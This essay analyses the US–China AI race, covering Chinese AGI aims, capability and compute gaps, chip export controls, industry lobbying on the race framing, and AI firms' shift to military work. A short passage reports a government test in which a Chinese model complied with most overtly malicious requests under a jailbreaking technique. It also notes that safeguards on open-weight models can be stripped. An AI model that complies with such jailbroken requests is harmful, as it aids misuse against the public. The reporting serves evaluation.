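Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, *Bloomberg* reported that Alibaba's chief executive had called AGI the company's primary objective, and Chan says DeepSeek talks about it too. The government has taken an interest in these companies. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report, and that the state announced an AI investment fund of 8.2 billion dollars.

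Private ambition of this kind resembles the American situation, in which companies set out to build AGI before the government adopted that goal. The American companies' budgets are far larger, though. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each. Chan concludes that if only compute and the race to AGI mattered, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

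Official language may be changing. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they also cite an NBC News report of October 2025 headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Such talk is some evidence of interest, and the evidence would be stronger if the government also began to move chips, researchers and money into a single effort.

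China's military ambitions are clearer. Anthropic writes that strategists in the People's Liberation Army see "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces, as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass the US military. The army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. These purchases show what the army wants to do, but they are little evidence of how well the systems work. They are also compatible with Chan's account, since an army can use AI for targeting or hacking without planning to build AGI.

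### The threat assessment and the "most dangerous fiction"

In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The agencies say China is using its talent pool, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships to drive AI adoption at home and abroad. Their section on AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The public version is short, and the agencies may know more than they publish, but it describes much the same contest as Chan does.

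It also has little to do with democracy. The 2024 assessment warned that governments would probably use generative AI to repress critics beyond their borders. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention in the new edition of AI's role in election interference, disinformation or the advance of autocracy. The agencies now describe a threat to American economic competitiveness and military advantage. They may have dropped repression for political reasons, since the Trump administration has dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation, but the document no longer supports the moral case for a democratic lead.

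In his best-known argument, a book chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this claim, add that some of those people probably believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

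Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. He accepts that the United States and China are rivals in AI, and he thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely, as a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines* shows. He denies that China is racing for that advantage. In 2018 he and Cave wrote that race rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", and they gave China's ambition for global leadership as an example.

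The threat assessment and the chapter contradict each other less than their language suggests. The intelligence agencies describe a contest for leadership in AI as an industry and a military tool, and Chinese plans provide good evidence of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the claim that there is a contest for permanent dominance through superintelligence, and the agencies offer no evidence of one. It is a mistake to cite the 2030 target as proof of this second contest.

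He and Loke rely largely on policy documents, party journals and the views of advisers, but a government that wanted to surprise its rival would keep a project out of all three. Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. A large secret project would also have to take chips from a supply that Chinese companies already find too small, which would be hard to hide for long. Both are reasons to doubt that such a project exists, but they don't rule out one at an early stage.

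### How many months behind?

Chinese developers are close enough to American ones to matter, whatever Beijing intends. Chan estimates that their best models are "several months or more" behind the best American ones, based on tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks that a model performs on its own.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the lag for open-weight models at about four months since January 2026. This is a convenient proxy for China's lag because many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but it includes American open-weight models and leaves out closed Chinese ones. Leaving those out is becoming a bigger problem, because Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If so, China's lag could be shorter than the open-weight figure.

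In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. This measure is closer to what governments worry about than a general index is, but it covers a single field, and a model may be further behind at hacking than at mathematics. The two estimates are similar enough to suggest that the gap is a matter of months, but they don't justify much more precision.

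A comparison of public models can also miss models that developers haven't released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so for a time most people couldn't use or test the best American model. Chinese developers may hold models back too. The side with more unreleased ability has a larger lead than the public figures show, and outsiders can't tell how much larger.

A four-month lag means a larger difference in capability when models are improving quickly than when progress is slow. The difference could therefore grow even if the lag stays the same, which is one reason Anthropic can worry about a narrow gap and still describe the American position as strong.

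Chinese developers have stayed this close partly by copying. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious but says they do not fully explain the progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and American researchers recognise innovations in Chinese papers. If he is right, stopping distillation would probably slow Chinese developers but not stop them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar view of the longer term: if American developers reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, much as the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. This would not apply if the American lead became decisive immediately.

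The lag is also a poor measure of adoption. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Chan. Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads are free, and one person may download a model many times without using it for anything important. Anthropic counters that businesses still use open-weight Chinese models less than closed frontier ones. American companies also earn far more from their models, so China can lead in downloads while being well behind in commercial use.

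### How much less compute?

Estimates of compute make the gap look much larger. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which Anthropic cites, found that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

This comparison of two companies leaves out other suppliers on both sides. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips. In China, Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Huawei expects to make 750,000 units of its latest one. These unit counts can overstate China's position, because each Chinese chip is likely to remain well behind Nvidia's best in processing, memory capacity and the speed at which it moves data. Huawei partly compensates by linking hundreds of chips into one system, but this uses more electricity. Both unit counts are also plans, and Chinese factories have struggled to make advanced chips in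 volume.

Huawei's output does not include all the compute Chinese developers use, because they have used smuggled American chips and rented American chips in foreign data centres. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington strengthened its restrictions. That is a forecast based on a policy Anthropic wants, not the present ratio. With looser controls, China would have more American compute and the ratio would presumably be smaller.

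Domestic companies supplied 41 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, with about half of that coming from Huawei, whereas before 2023 Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more. This measures how far China has replaced foreign suppliers in its own market. Huawei could have this share while making a tiny fraction of what Nvidia makes, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and American rules restrict what it can sell to China. A high domestic share could even result from a shortage of chips in China.

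China's models have so far lagged only slightly, even though it has far less compute. Chan attributes this to a combination of more efficient designs, smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation. Anthropic stresses the last three, which governments could try to stop. Chan thinks the controls have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress in the long run. The effect of tighter controls depends heavily on how much each factor contributed, which neither Chan nor Anthropic can show.

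Compute also affects how much a country can do with a model after training it. A developer that is four months behind but has a fraction of the chips can serve fewer customers and run fewer AI agents at once. The lag in months doesn't measure this capacity, which may be where the American advantage is greatest.

### Safety promises and safety tests

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, compared them with the commitments that sixteen companies, mostly Western, had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed in Seoul. The two texts closely resemble each other and sometimes use identical language. In both, companies promise to red-team their own models (attack them to find severe dangers), be open about what the models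 can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety.

The main difference is that the Seoul commitments focus on red lines, meaning thresholds of risk that a model should not cross, and on what a company will do if a model crosses them. The Chinese text lacks this focus, though it has more on protecting data and infrastructure and includes a specific line on open-source safety. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show companies that it welcomed AI.

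Both sets of commitments are voluntary, but the Chinese set has official support. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. An earlier pledge from that alliance became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the Chinese commitments could develop into law in the same way. Singer wrote a month after the signing, so he could compare only the promises, not what the companies did about them.

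The later record is poor. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Companies may have run tests they didn't publish, but the seventeen had promised openness, among other things. Anthropic gives no matching count for American developers, so it is hard to say how large the difference is.

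The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gave models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, from May 2025, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But it comes from one kind of jailbreak, and another might have worked better on the American models. The compliance rate also doesn't show how much the answers would have helped someone cause harm. Because R1 is open-weight, a determined user can remove its safeguards instead of using a jailbreak, so better refusals would protect mainly against casual misuse. The result is more than a year old, though Anthropic cites an independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April 2026,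 that found a similar pattern in requests about weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic sells models that compete with these, and it uses the results to argue for an American lead. That is a reason to check the underlying studies, but it does not make the results wrong. They are good evidence that some leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, but much weaker evidence that China is indifferent to safety. Chinese officials have shown more concern about safety than is evident in what companies publish or how their models behave. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, that a resolution of the party leadership in 2024 proposed an oversight system for AI security, and that Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025.

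### Could the framing create the race?

Public evidence indicates fairly clearly that China wants to be the leading AI power, to spread AI through its economy and army, and to stop depending on American chips. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but the government has not visibly made that a national goal, and the people closest to policy seem not to expect AGI soon.

This could change, and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because it might come true. If American officials announce a race for lasting dominance and act accordingly, Chinese leaders have to consider what happens to them if the winner really would gain that dominance. They might then start the AGI programme that proponents of the race framing had assumed already existed, and American officials would take it as proof that they had been right.

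Semiconductors are a partial precedent. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan thinks two waves of American controls accelerated the effort. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its chip manufacturer in Taiwan and blocked the sale of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration then restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and again in 2023. Chinese policymakers responded by making self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Similarly, on AI itself, the US Intelligence Community writes that America's leading position "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems".

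The precedent concerns US actions more than US rhetoric. Race framing may have contributed to those actions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note reports that the Biden controls were partly an attempt to secure a lead in AGI. But the first wave of controls came well before ChatGPT made AGI a common topic in Washington, and even the October 2022 controls came a few weeks before its release. Ordinary concerns about Huawei and the Chinese military would probably have led to some of the controls anyway.

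Rhetoric is also only one of the things that could persuade Beijing. Chinese leaders can watch American companies race one another to AGI, spend hundreds of billions of dollars and release more capable models every few months. If they came to believe that AGI was near, it would probably be because of what the models could do, and they would still have that evidence if American politicians stopped using the word "race".

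Competition between American companies could therefore draw China into a race between states, even if neither government wanted one. Framing AI as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states would make this more likely, because Beijing would see how the winner intended to use its advantage.

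## Who has promoted the race framing, and for which policies?

Technology executives, a federal commission, think tanks and advisers to the last two presidents have all argued that the United States is in an AI race with China. To win it, some want to stop selling China advanced chips, while others want to sell China more of them. Many have also cited the race when asking the government for money or lighter regulation.

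*When the Chips are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the race framing. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws on the paper, collects what companies and investors said about China in advertisements, testimony and submissions to the government. It compares these statements with the policies they wanted, the contracts they won and their ties to officials.

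A history like this can show who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but not what the government would have done without them. It also starts from the industry, so it is likely to find industry influence. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators. Paul Triolo similarly writes in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that policymakers and think tanks in particular see the competition as zero-sum.

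Two of the paper's four authors, Hashim and Lu, are Transformer's editor and one of its writers. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND. The article names both think tanks among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Transformer discloses its connection to the foundation and includes the foundation in its account.

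### From China's plan to the chip controls

In 2017, the year China announced its goal for 2030, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker article that Transformer cites.

Mark Zuckerberg used the race argument to oppose regulation in 2018. Testifying before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, he said that if senators restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was still making a version of this argument in August 2026, when he wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report.

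The National Security Commission on AI gave the framing official backing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. It warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, all of which would benefit the industry. But it also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would cost some American companies sales.

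The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 directly targeted the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). WIRED, which Transformer cites, traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. Another was Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic. In this account, researchers and officials did most of the work on the controls, which fits He and Heeks's explanation better than the idea that companies persuaded Washington that it was in a race.

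After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, key members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI. Many people in Washington came to believe that it would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

### What senators heard

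Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. After sorting passages by theme, Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often used and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

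William Dally of Nvidia asked senators to balance national security against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned them not to copy China's state-driven approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted to promote AI that strengthened open societies and democracy.

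These witnesses did not use China to argue against all regulation. Gupta agreed that "something needs to be done", and IBM's representative proposed "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI.

Leach sees a contradiction in how industry witnesses testified that AI was unstoppable but also so fragile that regulation might make it stagnate. The race framing removes much of this contradiction, because AI could be inevitable worldwide even if American leadership in it was not. A senator who accepted both claims would have a reason to regulate lightly.

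Leach quotes representative passages but does not count how often each theme appeared. Some passages under "AI nationalism" concern small businesses or free expression and mention no foreign rival. Leach writes that ten of the sixteen participants were industry representatives, although the paper lists 21 witnesses. Leach shows that the theme was present and that senators repeated it, but not that they learned it from companies.

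The industry then became more opposed to regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website carrying the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that uncoordinated state laws would let China surge ahead.

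Companies also oppose regulation without mentioning China. According to TechCentral.ie, research from Trinity College Dublin found that "regulation stifles innovation" is among the dominant narratives the industry uses to resist rules. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta might well have fought the same state laws even if China had no AI industry. The race framing gave them an argument that could also persuade politicians with little interest in the companies' profits.

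### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, the new White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 gave the administration a justification afterwards and prompted new calls for deregulation, but it cannot have caused a decision that Trump made on the day it was released.

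The next day Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data and AI services to the Pentagon, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan.

That March, companies sent the White House their proposals for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, according to Transformer. The company wanted faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a passage quoted in the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Google's submission used more neutral language, describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

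The China argument fits some of OpenAI's requests better than others. Data centres directly affect how much compute each country has. Copyright could matter too if Chinese developers train on material that American ones cannot use, but looser rules would save OpenAI money and legal trouble regardless of China. The government's use of chatbots seems less likely to keep American models ahead, although it might help the government itself compete.

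In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters of the moratorium warned America would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress did not enact the moratorium, but the July Action Plan also discouraged state regulation. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, approving infrastructure faster and buying more AI for the government.

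These policies overlap heavily with OpenAI's requests, but that does not show that OpenAI persuaded anyone. Several of the officials responsible had worked in technology investment and probably already held similar views. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology appointee, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

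The industry has since begun spending on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own.

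The AI Now Institute finds that industry and national security figures have also used the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules for large American technology companies. These rules mostly concern competition and the treatment of users, not the safety of new models, which again makes it hard to separate the rivalry with China from ordinary business interests.

### Should America sell China its chips?

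Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to win the AI race, but Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips, while Nvidia wants to sell them there. Their dispute is partly about what winning means. Anthropic expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years, so it cares a great deal about who has the most compute in those years. Nvidia describes victory as spreading American technology around the world.

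The Biden administration mostly acted on a view like Anthropic's. Trump's advisers have been divided, but Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If he is right, there is less reason to give up a large foreign market for a temporary advantage in compute.

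In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander argues for export controls on chips, citing projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute expected the United States to add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington also let China buy one of the chip models then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. These figures cover only the compute added in one year and depend on how many chips China would buy, but the effect is so large that the estimates could be well off and still support his argument.

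Supporters of chip sales share Ding's worry that controls push China to make its own chips. According to Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy magazine, it is no less likely that the Biden-era controls encouraged innovation in China than that they held it back. Alexander, much like Amodei, answers that China would build its own chips anyway. If controls do speed up that effort, the question is whether China loses more compute now than it gains later.

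The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* raises another objection, that poorly communicated controls have led other countries to push out American suppliers in favour of local ones. This is a good reason to treat friendly customers predictably, but it does not show that America should sell its best chips to China, because Washington could sell freely to its allies and still refuse to sell to China.

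Nvidia's position fits its business. Licensing requirements on the H20, a chip it had designed for China, led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold inventory. Self-interest explains only part of Anthropic's position. Anthropic sells no chips, and controls would weaken its Chinese competitors. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also compete with Chinese AI companies, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents them, has opposed stronger controls. Anthropic's beliefs about AGI probably account for some of the difference, and the other companies' larger businesses abroad may too.

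The US administration has cited leadership in AI as a reason both to sell chips and to restrict them. In April 2026 a House committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, reports that the committee's chairman called chip smuggling a "pervasive threat". A month later the US government cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). In November, however, the Commerce Department released its rule on foreign data centres and the United States signed the supply chain declaration. Rendall and colleagues regard the H200 sales as a sign that the administration is not racing consistently.

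### Would safety rules lose the race?

Amodei wants a lead over China and a common legal framework for American developers, and sees no conflict between the two. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also warned about authoritarian regimes that steal AI and use it for surveillance and propaganda.

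Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- A lead gained through faster development will last.
- Regulation slows development substantially.
- A country that races ahead without safeguards is safer overall.

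Abiri disputes the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But test scores also converge when both sides approach the top of the scale, and Chinese models have continued to lag by several months. The figures show that Chinese developers can follow quickly, but the remaining lead could still be valuable, especially to someone who expects a breakthrough soon.

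Abiri also argues that clear rules can make companies more innovative, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This claims too much, since a review Abiri cites concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. By analogy, AI rules might also have little effect on competitiveness, but none of this is good evidence that they would speed up development.

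The third assumption is the weakest. If AI helps small groups make biological weapons, Americans are in danger whether or not their companies are ahead, and abolishing tests for that ability makes the danger harder to detect.

Alexander tries to estimate the cost of a federal proposal and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would mainly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

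He starts with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests on budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a company would pay $25 million for the same work and estimates that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more, and suggested 1 percent in total. He allows another 1 percent for possible later demands, such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location.

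The 1 to 2 percent estimate therefore refers to added training costs and doesn't directly measure lost progress. Alexander converts it into compute. If America could train a model ten times larger than China's best one before the rules, it could train one about 9.8 times larger afterwards. Letting China buy advanced chips would make a far bigger difference. Even if the rules doubled the cost of training, which nobody in the debate expects of these laws, America could still train a model five times larger than China's best.

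This arithmetic depends on a large advantage in compute, on the rules staying modest, and on what counts as delay. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage gains in compute add equal amounts of time to the lead, 2 percent more compute adds roughly three to six days. A law that held back a finished model for a month would cause a delay five to ten times as long. A month is also a large share of the four to seven months by which the UK's AI Security Institute thinks China lags in cyber tasks. However, a developer could still use the model for its own research during that month unless the law also covered internal use. The estimate is convincing for laws that require disclosure and testing, but less so for laws that make a company wait for the government's permission.

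Advocates of light regulation can reply that small demands lead to larger ones. Alexander accepts that stricter rules could one day slow American AI, perhaps when China has solved its chip shortage in the 2030s, and he thinks the race argument against regulation would be relevant then. He already accepts that argument against some rules unrelated to catastrophic risk. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether the AI they use for decisions discriminates. A burden on so many users could slow adoption, the part of the race he thinks China is most likely to win.

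The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that Americans would obey any agreed rules but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. It compares this with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet nuclear arms control. It also argues that China is behind and gains if everyone else slows down. This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but it only slightly weakens Alexander's case for domestic safety rules, because his estimate already assumes that the rules burden only American companies.

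Some safety rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. So Alexander thinks it is too early to know whether safety regulation would shrink or increase the American lead. Abiri reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise, that no lead will last. The case for modest rules therefore does not depend on whether the American lead is secure.

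President Trump has shown little interest in this reasoning. In September 2026, he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while rejecting calls for a slowdown.

### Profit and belief

Much of the evidence against people who promote the race framing shows only that it is profitable. Leopold Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He could have written the essay to attract investors, but someone who sincerely expected the enormous build-out he called for would have made the same investments. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but they presumably wanted good relations with the new president whatever they thought about China.

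Showing that someone was insincere would require evidence that they said one thing about China and believed another. The closest example is Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The claim was probably false, since there is still no public sign of such a project. But the official was judging Altman's motives from outside, and Altman may have believed the claim.

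In 2016, Zuckerberg was courting the Chinese government and went jogging in Tiananmen Square. Two years later, he warned senators about Chinese competitors. The change was convenient for him, but it may also have been sincere.

Inconsistent demands are another possible sign. Alexander criticises people who say safety rules would hand China the race but support selling it advanced chips. Holding both positions makes little sense for anyone who thinks the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world. Sacks, whom he singles out, instead wants most of the world to use American technology. Lighter regulation and more chip sales could both serve that goal, so his positions do not contradict each other, though he may be wrong about the danger.

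Mentioning China also helps people win support in Washington. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret there that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Lobbyists who know this will bring up China whether or not they believe in the race, so what companies tell officials about China is poor evidence of what they think.

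## How did AI companies come to accept military work?

In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. By 2025 it had dropped its promise not to build weapons, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all let military or intelligence agencies use their models. OpenAI made the first of these changes without mentioning China or democracy, but references to them were common by the end of 2024.

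### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first major effort to use technology companies' AI. The software was supposed to help analysts search the video from 1,100 military drones so the US could better target its strikes against the Islamic State. Google won the contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it by working through another contractor, according to The Intercept (2018). Executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. The contract was part of Google's push to sell cloud services to the government, as Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) explains.

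The press revealed the contract in March 2018. The Washington Times (2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking the company to promise never to build "warfare technology". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) puts the number of signatures at about 4,000 and reports a dozen resignations. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March. She conceded that the backlash had driven the decision.

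In the principles it published that month, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technology made or used mainly to injure people or directly help someone do so, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The employees had asked for more. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

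The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group whose members included Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had already compared winning the global race to adopt AI with having nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Google still left Maven. According to Fortune (2024), the project continued under Palantir, a data analysis company with many military contracts.

### From bans to partnerships

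Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom the outlet consulted, thought the new wording allowed work supporting military operations as long as it did not directly involve weapons.

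OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer and more readable policy. It later added that it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was also discussing ways to prevent suicide among veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024). Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said many people had thought the old "blanket prohibition on military" ruled out such projects, as Futurism reported. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to allow military work. The Pentagon was exploring language models, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software, was a major defence contractor. Semafor noted at the time that Silicon Valley had already softened its attitude to the Pentagon.

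In July Altman argued publicly that the United States and its allies should lead in AI. OpenAI applied this argument to its national security work that autumn. On 24 October President Biden issued a memorandum to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security (quoted in Miller and Lennett, 2024). The same day, OpenAI (2024) published its own approach to national security, in which it wrote that AI can be used "to strengthen democratic values or to undermine them" (quoted in The Hill, *OpenAI outlines national security approach*).

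In early November, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama model. Two of them were from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy. Meta's terms prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised. It could do little to enforce this, because anyone could download the model. The chatbot may have been of little use, since the researchers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean".

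Within days, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) named China as a competitor, appealed to democratic values and wrote of "the global race for AI leadership". The uses he listed ranged from mundane tasks, such as summarising aircraft maintenance documents, to ones closer to combat, such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

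Gizmodo linked the announcement to the Reuters report. The report may well have influenced the timing and patriotic tone, but it is unlikely to have prompted the policy, because Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own software. The report did show that the old ban was one-sided, since American contractors had reason to obey Meta's terms while Chinese military researchers could ignore them. Meta also had a separate interest in presenting Llama as open source. Fortune (2024) noted that Clegg used the phrase "open source" 13 times shortly after the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the term, had published a definition that excluded Llama.

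Anthropic had taken a smaller step in June, when it wrote contractual exceptions to its usage policy so that selected government agencies could use its model Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Examples included identifying covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its restrictions on censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

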